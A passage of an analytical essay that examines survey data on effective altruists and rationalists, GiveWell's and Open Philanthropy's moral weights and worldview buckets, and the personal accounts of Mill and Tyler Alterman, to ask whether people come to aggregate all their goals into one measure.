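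So about a quarter of all respondents had moved to long-term causes. This might be what Ngo calls value systematization, if they came to see helping poor people today as one case of helping anyone at any time. They might equally have kept the same values and changed their minds about how dangerous AI is. The survey results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How much members give

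Giving money is a harder test of commitment than stating opinions about causes. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had 2,056 respondents, 1,423 of whom reported how much they donated in 2019. The median respondent gave 2.96 per cent of income, or 2.0 per cent after the analysts replaced missing and zero incomes with typical figures for similar people. On that adjusted basis, 20 per cent of respondents gave at least a tenth. The low median is not due to students, since full-time workers earning more than $10,000 gave a similar share, 2.92 per cent. The organisers have not asked directly about donation levels since.

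Strict impartial maximization would require far more. According to Rethink Priorities, a family of four living on $50,000 after tax is richer than about 83 per cent of the world's households. Suppose welfare depends on the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $50,000. A donor who counts a stranger's welfare the same as her own should then keep giving until she too lives on $1,000. In practice, she would lose the job that pays for her donations, so if she needs $20,000 to keep working, she should keep that much and give away the rest.

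| Income | Strict maximization | As a share of income | At the survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $5,000 | 20% | $740 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | 60% | $1,480 |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | 80% | $2,960 |

The $20,000 is a guess, but no plausible figure would make the two columns of gifts match. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism does not require giving this much. Some members also contribute mainly through their work, which donation figures don't include.

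Under strict maximization, the share of income given rises steeply with income. Someone who gives less could still be maximizing if she put a larger fixed weight on her own welfare. Giving 2.96 per cent of $50,000 would be right for someone who valued her own welfare nearly 50 times as much as a stranger's, but she would then have to give away all of any pay rise. Rethink Priorities instead found that donations were roughly proportional to income, with a noticeable cluster of people giving exactly 10 per cent. Fixed weights could not explain this unless people valued their own welfare more the more they earned.

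A simpler explanation is that members follow a social rule, as people do when they tithe. Giving a constant share doesn't violate the axioms. A person will always give the same fraction if her utility is a weighted sum of the logarithms of what she keeps and what she gives. But this utility function isn't impartial, because the second thousand dollars she donates adds less to her utility than the first, even though it may do a stranger just as much good.

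Even members who have pledged to donate often give less than they promised. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities found that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge of at least 10 per cent of income gave a median of 7.22 per cent, though some were students or had only just pledged. In the 2020 data, people who said they were "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) gave a median of 4.58 per cent. Among those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014, the median was around 20 per cent.

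About 1.3 per cent of donors gave 60 per cent of the $10.7 million that respondents reported donating in 2019. Some of this concentration reflects differences in wealth, so it does not show how many of these donors were close to maximizing.

### Newcomb's problem

The clearest evidence of agreement among rationalists concerns a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers a person two boxes that it has already filled. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

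Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. People who take only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. This favours taking one box, but their choice can't change what is in the boxes, and whatever the boxes contain, taking both gets them $1,000 more. Both sides can say they are maximizing expected utility. They disagree about whether the probabilities should reflect what the choice is evidence of or only what it causes.

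LessWrong readers favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem by a wide margin. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the results of the 2012 survey, in which 61.4 per cent chose one box and 6.6 per cent chose two, while the rest were unsure, did not understand the question or skipped it. In a later poll on the forum, a majority were at least 99 per cent confident in taking one box. Among professional philosophers in 2020, about 31 per cent favoured one box and 40 per cent favoured two. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards two boxes in a 2009 survey, with 19 of 31 preferring two and eight preferring one.

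Two groups that had thought hard about the same problem therefore reached opposite majorities. Part of the gap may come from who reads LessWrong. When *Scientific American* readers wrote in about the puzzle in 1974, after an article that gave both arguments, about 74 per cent of 652 chose one box. Among LessWrong respondents who picked a side, 90 per cent did. Most LessWrong readers are atheists, and atheist philosophers tend to take both boxes, so their other beliefs would have predicted the opposite. Yudkowsky had argued for taking one box in 2008, and his influence is a likely reason so many of them agree. If so, they agree because they belong to the same community, and people who reflect on the problem elsewhere may not reach the same answer.

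### Bias questions and a hidden money pump

Rationalists do best on a standard reasoning puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell. Keys notes in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a report on the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops, that 46 per cent of LessWrong respondents got this right in 2012, compared with 14 per cent of subjects in an earlier academic study. Nobody had tested the respondents before they found the forum, so they may always have been good at puzzles.

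Time in the community does not clearly improve forecasting. The organiser of the LessWrong surveys scored 80 people who had answered a set of probability questions in 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The average was 0.213. People who had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's main essays scored 0.212, and those in the community for more than five years scored 0.202. These differences from the average are too small to mean much in groups of this size. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the essays, while the worst had read nearly all of them.

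The 2024 survey included a test for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Half of the respondents gave separate probabilities for a forecast about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about US government spending cuts, which averaged 36.4 and 23.1 per cent. The other half gave a single probability that both would come true, which averaged 25.9 per cent. That average should not be higher than 23.1 per cent, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the two forecasts were independent, the separate averages would imply a probability of about 8 per cent that both would come true.

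The same survey contained something closer to a money pump. The organiser scattered four questions through it that formed a loop, and the median answers were as follows:

- Five extra points of IQ are worth $20,000.
- A year's use of AI chatbots is worth a loss of 0.65 IQ points.
- A month of LessWrong is worth $5.
- A month of LessWrong is worth 0.9 times as much as a month of chatbots.

The first two answers imply that chatbots are worth 0.65 × $4,000 = $2,600 a year, or about $217 a month. The last two imply a value of $5 ÷ 0.9, or about $5.60 a month. The first value is nearly 40 times the second.

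This comparison is rough because it combines the medians of slightly different groups, and a person may reasonably value five points of IQ at more or less than five times one point. Some people may also have named a fair price for a website when the organiser wanted to know what it was worth to them. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap. One respondent noticed the inconsistency and declined to answer the last question. Another had suspected that the questions formed a loop, answered without checking, and later stood by the result, apart from a question they had probably misread. Few groups know the argument against inconsistent exchange rates better than this one, but its members don't seem to have a consistent set of rates in mind.

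### A year after a rationality workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality surveyed people before its four-day workshops and again about a year later. Following the same people gives better evidence of change than a single survey, but there was no control group. Of the 196 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 and answered the first questionnaire, 135 answered the second. Keys reports changes as effect sizes, measured in standard deviations among participants before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

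| Outcome | Effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder goals | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Puzzle about Jack, Anne and George | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
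| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two largest effects are among the least trustworthy. Participants rated themselves, and Keys points out that the workshops had taught them to plan for obstacles and enlist their emotions, so they knew which answers sounded good. Among the bias questions, the share of correct answers to the puzzle rose from 34 to 43 per cent, which could be chance. The group as a whole showed no significant anchoring, framing or overconfidence bias, so the tests for these could not have detected an improvement. The sample was too small, partly because each person answered the bias questions only once, either before or after the workshop.

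The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have other causes. People may sign up when they feel stuck and then recover anyway. Keys argues that ordinary ageing explains little, because conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year in people this young. If everyone who skipped the second questionnaire had stayed the same, the real effects would be 69 per cent as large as those in the table.

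The results suggest that participants came to feel more effective, but none of the outcome questions covered changes in their goals, such as coming to want fewer things. Someone who had started to subordinate everything to one goal would probably have neglected other parts of life. On average, though, satisfaction with friendships held steady, and satisfaction with romantic relationships rose slightly.

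### Mental health

If trying to maximize the good does push out everything else, effective altruists' mental health might suffer. In a 2018–19 survey of 303 effective altruists, 45 per cent had a diagnosis of at least one mental disorder, compared with national rates of at most about 25 per cent in the countries where members of the movement live. The survey may overstate the gap, because people with mental health problems are more likely to answer a survey about them. Respondents who were more involved in the movement had slightly better mental health, but the difference was not significant.

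A second survey, in 2021, was aimed at members who were already struggling and drew 352 responses. Among those who said what they needed help with, 66 per cent named anxiety, 60 per cent depression and 49 per cent burnout. Because the survey targeted struggling members, these figures cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are among members overall.

Members' estimates of what does the most good seem to depend partly on what would help them, rather than being fully impartial. In the 2018–19 survey, 72 per cent of respondents who thought they could personally benefit from mental health resources agreed that providing them to members was an effective use of the movement's resources, compared with 43 per cent of other respondents. Part of this difference may arise because people who have been ill know better what treatment is worth.

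Wise, Low and Darnell (2025) mention a third specialised survey, from 2023, but none of the three aimed to represent the whole movement. Their paper, *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, relies mainly on the much larger EA Survey of 2022, in which most respondents said involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. Highly engaged members did not differ significantly from others. Newer and younger members and students reported slightly greater benefits.

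This is evidence that the movement doesn't make most of its members miserable. However, Wise and colleagues warn that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and that, as far as they know, nobody has compared members with similar people outside the movement. The under-representation is especially serious here because, if the people who took maximization most literally were also the most likely to burn out and leave, a survey of current members would miss them.

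### Who joins and what joining changes

To separate the effects of joining from traits people already had, researchers would need to question people before they joined, follow them even if they left, and compare them with similar people who never joined. The workshop study did the first and part of the second. The other surveys mostly compare newer members with long-standing ones, or ask people to recall how they have changed.

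Selection probably explains much of the agreement about methods. EA Survey respondents tended to say that the movement's abstract principles drew them in more than its causes did, and 57 per cent thought it at least probable that they would have joined even if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about most. The evidence that members' views changed is stronger for causes, because many members remember switching, most often towards the long term. They still disagree about which cause should come first, and about risk and the far future.

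Members' behaviour has moved least towards what a maximizer would do. Members who have been involved longer give more, but Rethink Priorities cautions that this may reflect who stays as well as how people change. The most favourable group to compare with a maximizer is the members who were earning to give, meaning they had chosen their careers in order to donate, and who had been involved for at least five years. Half of them still kept about four fifths of their income or more.

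## Charitable organisations that calculate expected value

Effective altruists rarely write down how much of one goal they would give up for another, so surveys provide only indirect evidence of these trade-offs. Some of the movement's organisations do write them down, because they compare many ways of spending other people's money and publish their reasons. Unlike individuals, they also don't have to balance this work against family or hobbies. Their spreadsheets are therefore a good place to check whether reflection leads anyone to combine several goals into one sum.

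Holden Karnofsky and his co-worker Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell around 2007 to find the charities that help people most per dollar. GiveWell approved $418 million in grants in its 2025 grantmaking year. By late 2026, it expected to grant more than $1 billion that year, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*.

### How GiveWell builds an estimate

GiveWell measures every programme in the same unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption (roughly, what they spend on goods and services) for one year. It calls the values it assigns to other outcomes moral weights. GiveWell (2025) lists these examples:

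| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

If a malaria programme in Nigeria prevents the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, GiveWell counts each death prevented as 127 units, for a total of 12,700. Curing 100 children of clubfoot in both feet, with benefits that last 50 years, produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. The 0.237 is the severity of the condition on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). GiveWell then adds other benefits, such as higher earnings later in life, and makes adjustments, such as assuming that a programme will usually work less well in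 ordinary use than it did in a trial.

Finally, GiveWell divides the total by the cost and compares the result with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. GiveWell estimates the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar. If the malaria programme cost $500,000, it would produce 0.0254 units per dollar, or about 8.5 times the benchmark. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only programmes that reached 8 times the benchmark. By May 2026 it had lowered this threshold to 6 times.

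GiveWell's bar implies a maximum price it would pay to save a life. For a five-year-old, if the programme had no other benefits, that price was about $5,600 when the bar was 8 and about $7,400 when it was 6, with the same moral weights. GiveWell can lower the bar when it expects to have more money, so the price rises with its budget, as it would for Yudkowsky's hospital administrator.

GiveWell describes its cost-effectiveness estimates as extremely rough and uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes. When two estimates are close, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record.

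### Where the moral weights come from

In 2008, GiveWell hoped to find the best charities under several definitions of value and let donors choose among them. By 2017 it was asking staff for their personal weights and combining the results. By early 2019 this method produced values of 48 for a child's life and 85 for an adult's. The results changed from year to year as staff joined and left.

In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell. Respondents cared more than GiveWell's staff did about preventing deaths relative to raising incomes, and much more about young children relative to adults. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. It then consulted about 70 of its largest donors to set weights for particular ages. The resulting curve gives 60 per cent of the weight to the donors' answers, 30 per cent to the years of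 life a person loses by dying, and 10 per cent to the views of one staff member whose weights were near the median.

These percentages are a compromise, and GiveWell says so. It calls its approach ad hoc and says that it remains unsatisfied with it.

Many of the people surveyed also rejected the kind of comparison GiveWell needed. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, about 38 per cent chose to save children's lives however many cash transfers the survey offered instead, up to a total of $10 million. Some may have misunderstood small probabilities or wanted to avoid looking callous. In 2025, IDinsight tried several ways of reducing such problems in Kenya and India, but its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents still said no number of cash transfers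 would outweigh saving one more child's life. Nearly everyone refused to trade off cash against access to family planning for a young woman.

If these people meant what they said, they either value a life infinitely more than income, which violates continuity, or think the two cannot be compared, which violates completeness. GiveWell needs a finite number, so it has to decide how much weight to give their answers. In *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, a GiveWell podcast recorded in May 2026, Hassenfeld says that such questions have no clear true answers and that GiveWell has no special ability to settle them.

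### A moral weight that reverses a ranking

GiveWell has calculated how its estimates would change if it doubled the value it places on income. A programme that only raises incomes would be rated twice as valuable, while one that prevents children's deaths would be rated about 20 per cent more valuable, because healthier children tend to earn more as adults. In GiveWell's example, a health programme rated at 10 times the benchmark and an income programme rated at 6 times would both rise to 12 times.

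If the income programme starts at 7 instead, and k is the new value of doubling someone's consumption, the income programme scores 7k. The health programme scores 8 + 2k, because about a fifth of its value comes from higher income.

| Value of doubling consumption (k) | Health programme | Income programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |

If the weight on income rose by more than 60 per cent, the income programme would score higher than the other, even though neither programme had changed. The cash benchmark would also become more valuable, but that would reduce both scores by the same proportion. GiveWell has made larger changes before, as when it more than doubled the weight for a child's death after the survey.

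GiveWell now uses two exchange rates between saving lives and raising incomes. In September 2025, it announced that it would spend up to $10 million in the first year on income programmes, and would judge them as if saving a life were worth about 50 times as much as doubling someone's income for a year (GiveWell, 2025). It kept the usual ratio of about 100 for everything else. An income programme could therefore qualify at about 4 times the benchmark by the standard weights, when the general bar was 8 times. If all $10 million went to programmes that only just qualified, GiveWell would lose about 120,000 units of value by its standard weights, as much as it assigns to saving nearly 900 five-year-olds.

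This is the kind of loss that the argument for consistent exchange rates warns about. GiveWell accepts the risk because some of its donors, its staff and the people it helps value income more highly than GiveWell does in its standard weights. It has set aside some money for a view that differs from its own. If it were only unsure which ratio was right, it could average the two and apply the result to every programme. GiveWell still rejects programmes under the second rate. In May 2026, it said that the main cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly fell below even the threshold for income programmes.

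### Why a high estimate should be marked down

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, Karnofsky (2011) argued that a donor who knows how much good charities usually do should assume that a very high estimate is partly due to error. The rougher the estimate, the closer she should stay to what she believed before she saw it. GiveWell (2017) still recommends the essay to readers of its page on cost-effectiveness.

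If her prior beliefs and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjustment is

adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose she thinks charities produce 10 units of good per $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. She then reads three estimates.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | w | Adjusted value |
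|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0099 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10.1 |

The charity with the most modest estimate comes out well ahead, because only that estimate has enough evidence behind it to change her mind much. If the likely error grows as fast as the claim, a larger claim can make a charity look slightly worse. She can therefore resist Pascal's mugger without putting a limit on her utility.

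The problem is worse for someone who compares many charities. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose ten charities are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking charity will seem about 15 units better than it is, on average, because the donor has picked the one whose estimate erred most in its favour. Large errors do occur. In 2011, GiveWell found that mistakes in a widely used published estimate had put it off by a factor of about 100.

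The adjusted figure is still the expected value given everything the donor knows, and the raw estimate is only one piece of evidence about it. But the adjustment depends on her prior. A bell-curve prior gives extraordinary charities almost no probability. If she thought that a few charities might really be thousands of times better than average, she would mark down extreme estimates much less, and the mugger might persuade her.

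### One long argument or several short ones

Karnofsky went further in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He still describes GiveWell as fundamentally about maximization, but questions how an organisation should reach its decisions. Sequence thinking, by his definition as quoted in *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, relies on a single model of the world. The thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions they lead to against one another.

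The two methods treat extreme numbers differently. Suppose an argument for funding some research has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. The whole argument then has about a 35 per cent chance of being right. If the claimed benefit is 100,000 times larger than the alternative's, multiplying it by that chance still gives the research a far higher expected value. A cluster thinker limits how much one shaky argument can count, so a claimed benefit 100,000 times larger sways her little more than one ten times larger. She also asks whether experts agree and whether similar plans have worked before.

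Karnofsky values sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, because it exposes each assumption and can lead to surprising conclusions. He thinks cluster thinking is better for choosing what to do. Cluster thinking may be another way to make the same adjustment as in 2011, since a person who cannot calculate her prior can still notice that most of her other evidence points the other way. But it could also depart from expected utility, because weighing perspectives resembles voting, and votes, such as those of a company board, can produce circular preferences.

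### Dividing money among worldviews

Karnofsky faced this problem with much larger differences in value after he began advising Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on how to give away their fortune. The project grew into a separate foundation, Open Philanthropy, which took more risks than GiveWell in the hope that an occasional huge success would make up for many failures. It also considered causes that GiveWell left out, such as farm animals and the far future.

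In a podcast interview with The New York Times (2021), Karnofsky set out the case for comparing charitable causes on a single scale. A donor who funds both mosquito nets and treatment for intestinal worms should be able to say how much one is worth in terms of the other. If she can't, she may be doing a little of everything to feel good about herself. He then explained why Open Philanthropy didn't follow this argument fully.

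Campaigns against battery cages spared several hens a life in a cage for each dollar spent, while saving a person from malaria with bed nets cost a few thousand dollars. Suppose the figures are four hens per dollar and $4,000 per person. The money needed to save one person would then keep 16,000 hens out of cages. If sparing one hen is worth 1 per cent as much as saving a person, the campaigns do 160 times as much good as the nets and should get all the money. If it is worth a millionth as much, they do less than a fiftieth as much good and should get nothing. Karnofsky said that he had no idea what the right number was. Including future people makes the problem worse, because there could be so many of them that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh everything else.

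Open Philanthropy responded with what it calls worldview diversification. It divided its money into buckets and spent each according to a different moral outlook. It spent one bucket as though the suffering of farm animals mattered enormously and used another to help only humans. Karnofsky pointed out that a foundation could become the world's largest funder of farm animal welfare with perhaps a tenth of its budget. He did not want to miss that chance in case future generations decided that the treatment of chickens had been a terrible wrong, but he also did not want to commit the whole budget to animal welfare.

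Diminishing returns explain part of this, since they can lead even a strict maximizer to fund several causes. But Karnofsky said that even if assigning probabilities and values led to putting everything into one cause, Open Philanthropy would divide its money among worldviews instead.

Open Philanthropy sets exchange rates within a bucket. In one update to its framework, it valued a year of healthy life as much as an increase of 2 in the natural logarithm of income. Doubling an income raises its logarithm by about 0.69, so the year is worth about 2.9 doublings, compared with GiveWell's 2.3. The division into buckets leaves the rates between them unset, such as how many hens matter as much as one child, or how many lives saved today are worth as much as a given reduction in extinction risk.

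This can be wasteful. Suppose the human bucket funds a grant that saves 100 lives over one that saves 99 lives and also spares a million hens. The animal bucket funds a campaign that spares 5 million hens over one that spares 4.9 million and also saves ten lives. Together they save 100 lives and spare 5 million hens. The two rejected options would have saved 109 lives and spared 5.9 million hens, which is better by both outlooks. Trades between the buckets can avoid such losses. If trading continued until no further deal was better by both outlooks, the resulting grants might look as though they followed a shared exchange rate between lives and hens, but that rate would depend on the size of each budget and the grants available, without anyone having decided what a hen is worth.

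GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving expects this to bring the cost-effectiveness of the weakest programmes GiveWell funds roughly into line with its own minimum standard. A maximizer would do the same, moving money between pools until the last dollar does equal good in each. But this equalizes returns between two funders of programmes for people alive today, so it doesn't change the rates for hens and future people.

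### A parliament of moral outlooks

Rethink Priorities built a moral parliament tool for donors who want help with the same problem. A donor fills an imaginary parliament with delegates for different moral outlooks, giving more seats to the outlooks she finds more plausible. The delegates then divide a budget among charitable projects, under a rule she chooses. Rethink Priorities counts its digital tools for philanthropic decisions among its most influential work.

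Suppose she gives six seats to people who care only about humans alive today, three to people who also care about animals, and one to a person who also cares about future generations. They score three projects as follows.

| Outlook | Seats | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | Preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alive today | 6 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Animals too | 3 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Future generations too | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

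If she averages the scores, weighted by seats, nets score 10, hens 30 and preventing extinction about 1,002, so the single delegate for future generations decides where the whole budget goes. If she follows the outlook with the most seats, the whole budget goes to nets. If each delegation spends its own share, nets get 60 per cent of the budget, hens 30 per cent and preventing extinction 10 per cent.

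Averaging the delegates' scores is goal aggregation, and giving each delegation a share is close to worldview diversification. A donor can use the tool to see how much depends on which method she chooses, but she has to make the choice herself. Averaging also requires someone to choose a common scale for the scores, just as combining one person's goals does.

### Karnofsky against maximization

In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Karnofsky admitted that he used to think effective altruism's core idea of doing the most good was beyond criticism. He now thought it was dangerous if pursued without limits. He argued that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they want to maximize, and they disagree about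 it. Some want as many people as possible to live in the far future and others want close to the opposite, so the two groups would be enemies if both were uncompromising.

He also worried about honesty. Suppose 80 per cent of the utilitarians in the movement conclude that their theory requires keeping promises and 20 per cent conclude that it doesn't. The community would then be unusually untrustworthy, and the dishonest minority might make honesty seem less worthwhile to everyone else.

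But Karnofsky thought the movement mostly avoided these dangers, because its members were reasonable people with "a broad and mixed set of values". In his experience, they talked like maximizers more than they acted like them. They took jobs at organisations with unusual missions, gave more than most people, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. The survey figures on donations fit this description well.

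One reader replied that the stronger pressure is towards moderation, since people want to be liked and to lead normal lives. This reader added that effective altruism's own ideas include moderation, because people who are unsure what is good have reason to hedge. The reader compared this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI safe by keeping it uncertain about its goals. However, the parliament example shows that uncertainty doesn't always lead to moderation. It does if each outlook gets a share, but if the donor averages the outlooks' scores, the most extreme one can determine the choice.

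Others objected that Karnofsky had described maximizing done badly. Lying and betrayal have bad consequences, they argued, so a competent utilitarian would count those consequences and behave well. Karnofsky had anticipated this reply. He doubted that any such argument would persuade everyone, and even a minority could do great harm. Another reader asked how people would ever know that their calculations were good enough to trust. The objectors are right that the theory does not recommend naive calculation, but Karnofsky was concerned about what happens when thousands of fallible people adopt the theory. He pointed out that promoting a goal can be bad for that goal.

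One objection to Karnofsky's alternative was that common-sense morality can also lead to absurd conclusions if people follow it strictly. MacAskill has argued that a firm rule against causing deaths would keep everyone at home, because each car journey alters the traffic and so affects who dies in later accidents. A person who avoids maximization therefore still needs to know when to stop following her principles. Karnofsky had accepted this in the 2021 interview. When asked whether someone should save a valuable painting from a fire instead of a family, in order to sell it and buy mosquito nets, he gave reasons against it, such as the value of being predictable to other people. But he also thought it was fine to draw a line and say that the argument went too far.

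A reader who had defended maximizing described a different limit. This person maximized impact while working but also cared about feeling alive, and said it would be a lie to claim they went climbing only to do more good.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed two months after the essay appeared. Karnofsky later wrote that he would keep most of the essay but would make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring. He was unsure how to stop the movement from attracting and encouraging dangerous maximizers. He thought the most promising step was to argue openly against what he called hard-core utilitarianism, since effective altruists would not change their values just because someone asked them.

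### Aggregation inside boundaries

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy both aggregate goals within limits. GiveWell puts deaths, disability and income on one scale, and its published weights are a clearer case of goal aggregation than anything in the surveys. Open Philanthropy had similar exchange rates for health and income but chose not to set them between humans, animals and future generations. A single sum across those groups would have given nearly all the funding to one cause, whereas the goods on GiveWell's scale are close enough in value for several kinds of programme to be funded.

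Organisations have reasons for restraint that a private person lacks. They need support from donors who disagree with one another, and a foundation that spent everything on chicken welfare might lose its staff and its reputation. These pressures could explain some of the limits. They also make it harder to interpret the weights as any one person's values, since GiveWell's come partly from staff, partly from donors and partly from a survey in two countries.

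Karnofsky's reasoning is better evidence about reflection than the organisations' budgets. He understood the argument for consistent exchange rates well enough to explain it to a general audience, he spent years comparing causes professionally, and he controlled enough money for the answer to matter. The argument led him to change his mind about some questions, including how much farm animals matter, but he still declined to use it to decide how the whole budget should be divided.

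## Personal accounts of giving every goal one measure

Karnofsky was deciding how to spend a foundation's budget, and nobody expected him to weigh his family or free time by the same measure. Some people have tried to apply one measure to their whole lives, and a few have described what happened. Their accounts cover years, unlike any experiment on the axioms, but they are hard to check.

### Mill's crisis

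The philosopher John Stuart Mill learned from his father James, a follower of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, to judge everything by whether it promoted the greatest happiness. His father began teaching him Greek when he was about three, as Sayre notes in *John Stuart Mill*. At fifteen Mill read Bentham for himself. He recalls in *Autobiography* (1873) that the principle of utility became the keystone that held together everything he had learned. It "gave unity to my conceptions of things" and gave him a creed he could spend his life spreading. This unification is close to what Ngo means by value systematization.

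For the next five years Mill wanted to reform the world, and he tied his own happiness entirely to that goal. This seemed safe, because he could always enjoy some progress and would never finish the work. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and already in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once, and realized he would not. He had expected to find his happiness in pursuing the goal, and once the goal lost its appeal, the means no longer interested him either.

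He kept working through the winter out of habit, made speeches he could later barely remember, and told nobody how he felt. He blamed his education, in which his teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the general good. He now thought such associations were too artificial to survive much thought. He argued that analysis helps people understand how means lead to ends, but wears away feelings that have no other support. He no longer wanted any of the goals he had learned to pursue so well.

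Within about six months, a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved Mill to tears, and he was relieved to find that he could still feel. He gradually began to enjoy ordinary pleasures again, though he relapsed several times. Reading Wordsworth's poems in 1828 also helped.

Mill came to think that people find happiness only when they aim at something else for its own sake, such as an art or the welfare of others. He also decided that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their reasoning, and to keep the two in balance. But he kept happiness as his single measure, and says he never wavered in believing that it is the test of all rules of conduct.

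He asked himself whether success would make him happy, which was a poor test of his goal. A person can want a bad law repealed without expecting the repeal to bring them much joy. His answer showed only that he had been wrong to assume one public goal could supply all his happiness.

### Alterman's account

Tyler Alterman discovered effective altruism in 2013, after a youth full of songwriting, dancing and friends. He moved to the San Francisco area, helped start the movement's EA Global conferences and worked for the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

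An essay that used children's lives as a unit of currency had persuaded Alterman to join. It put the cost of saving a child at roughly $800. Alterman had little money, but he thought he could raise $800 in about two hours, so he concluded that if he watched a film instead, a child would die because of it. Yudkowsky had compared a console game with a donation, and Alterman now made the same comparison for every hour of his day. The $800 estimate was too low, and later ones were closer to $4,000. At that figure, two hours of raising money would have covered only a fifth of the cost of saving a child, but his reasoning would have been the same.

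He began working twelve to fourteen hours a day, including weekends. He stopped making art, let go of old friends and girlfriends, stopped calling his mother and gave up hope of becoming a father. He told himself he was an instrument that served the world, and he judged effective altruists who still cooked elaborate dinners. He asked the essay's author to write a sequel about time. The author declined and warned him that nobody can do only effective things without going crazy.

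After a couple of years, Alterman was losing energy. A friend of Elon Musk told him that even Musk made time for fun, and Alterman decided he had been wrong to ignore human frailty. He allowed himself leisure again, but only to help him keep working. When he watched films, part of him was impatient for them to refresh him. He went to bars only with people he hoped to work with, and wondered how to dance in a way that would make him more productive. He found a girlfriend within the movement, and they spent their evenings discussing strategy for the long-term future. None of this restored his energy, and he came to feel worse than he had without leisure.

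He fell into a severe depression, and from 2018 to 2021 he could do very little. He had lost touch with his old friends, and his new ones were colleagues whose work he did not want to interrupt. He tried the usual treatments but feared they would work, because he would then have to turn himself back into an instrument. He also tried to give up altruism, but he could not, just as he could not stop loving music.

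Alterman recovered his reasons for living by asking where his obligation came from. He did not believe that God, physics or society imposed it. He then reworked the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment in which a passer-by can rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond but will get muddy clothes. Alterman imagined that the universe had declared him good whatever he did, and asked whether he would still want to save the child. He decided that he would, and 96 per cent of the 697 people who answered his Twitter poll said the same, though he warned that the sample was biased. He concluded that he wanted to help people for its own sake, as he wanted love and dancing, and that he had been using guilt to force himself to do what he already wanted to do.

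His new view partly resembles a utility function. He says his moral desires are commensurable with his other desires, and compares them all to eating and sleeping, since a person needs both and gains nothing by asking which matters more. But he doesn't say how much of one he would trade for another, and he says he is still working out how to balance his goals. They still conflict, since an hour spent on a tango class could have gone into a conference on meat substitutes. He hopes that close-knit neighbourhoods can make such conflicts rarer.

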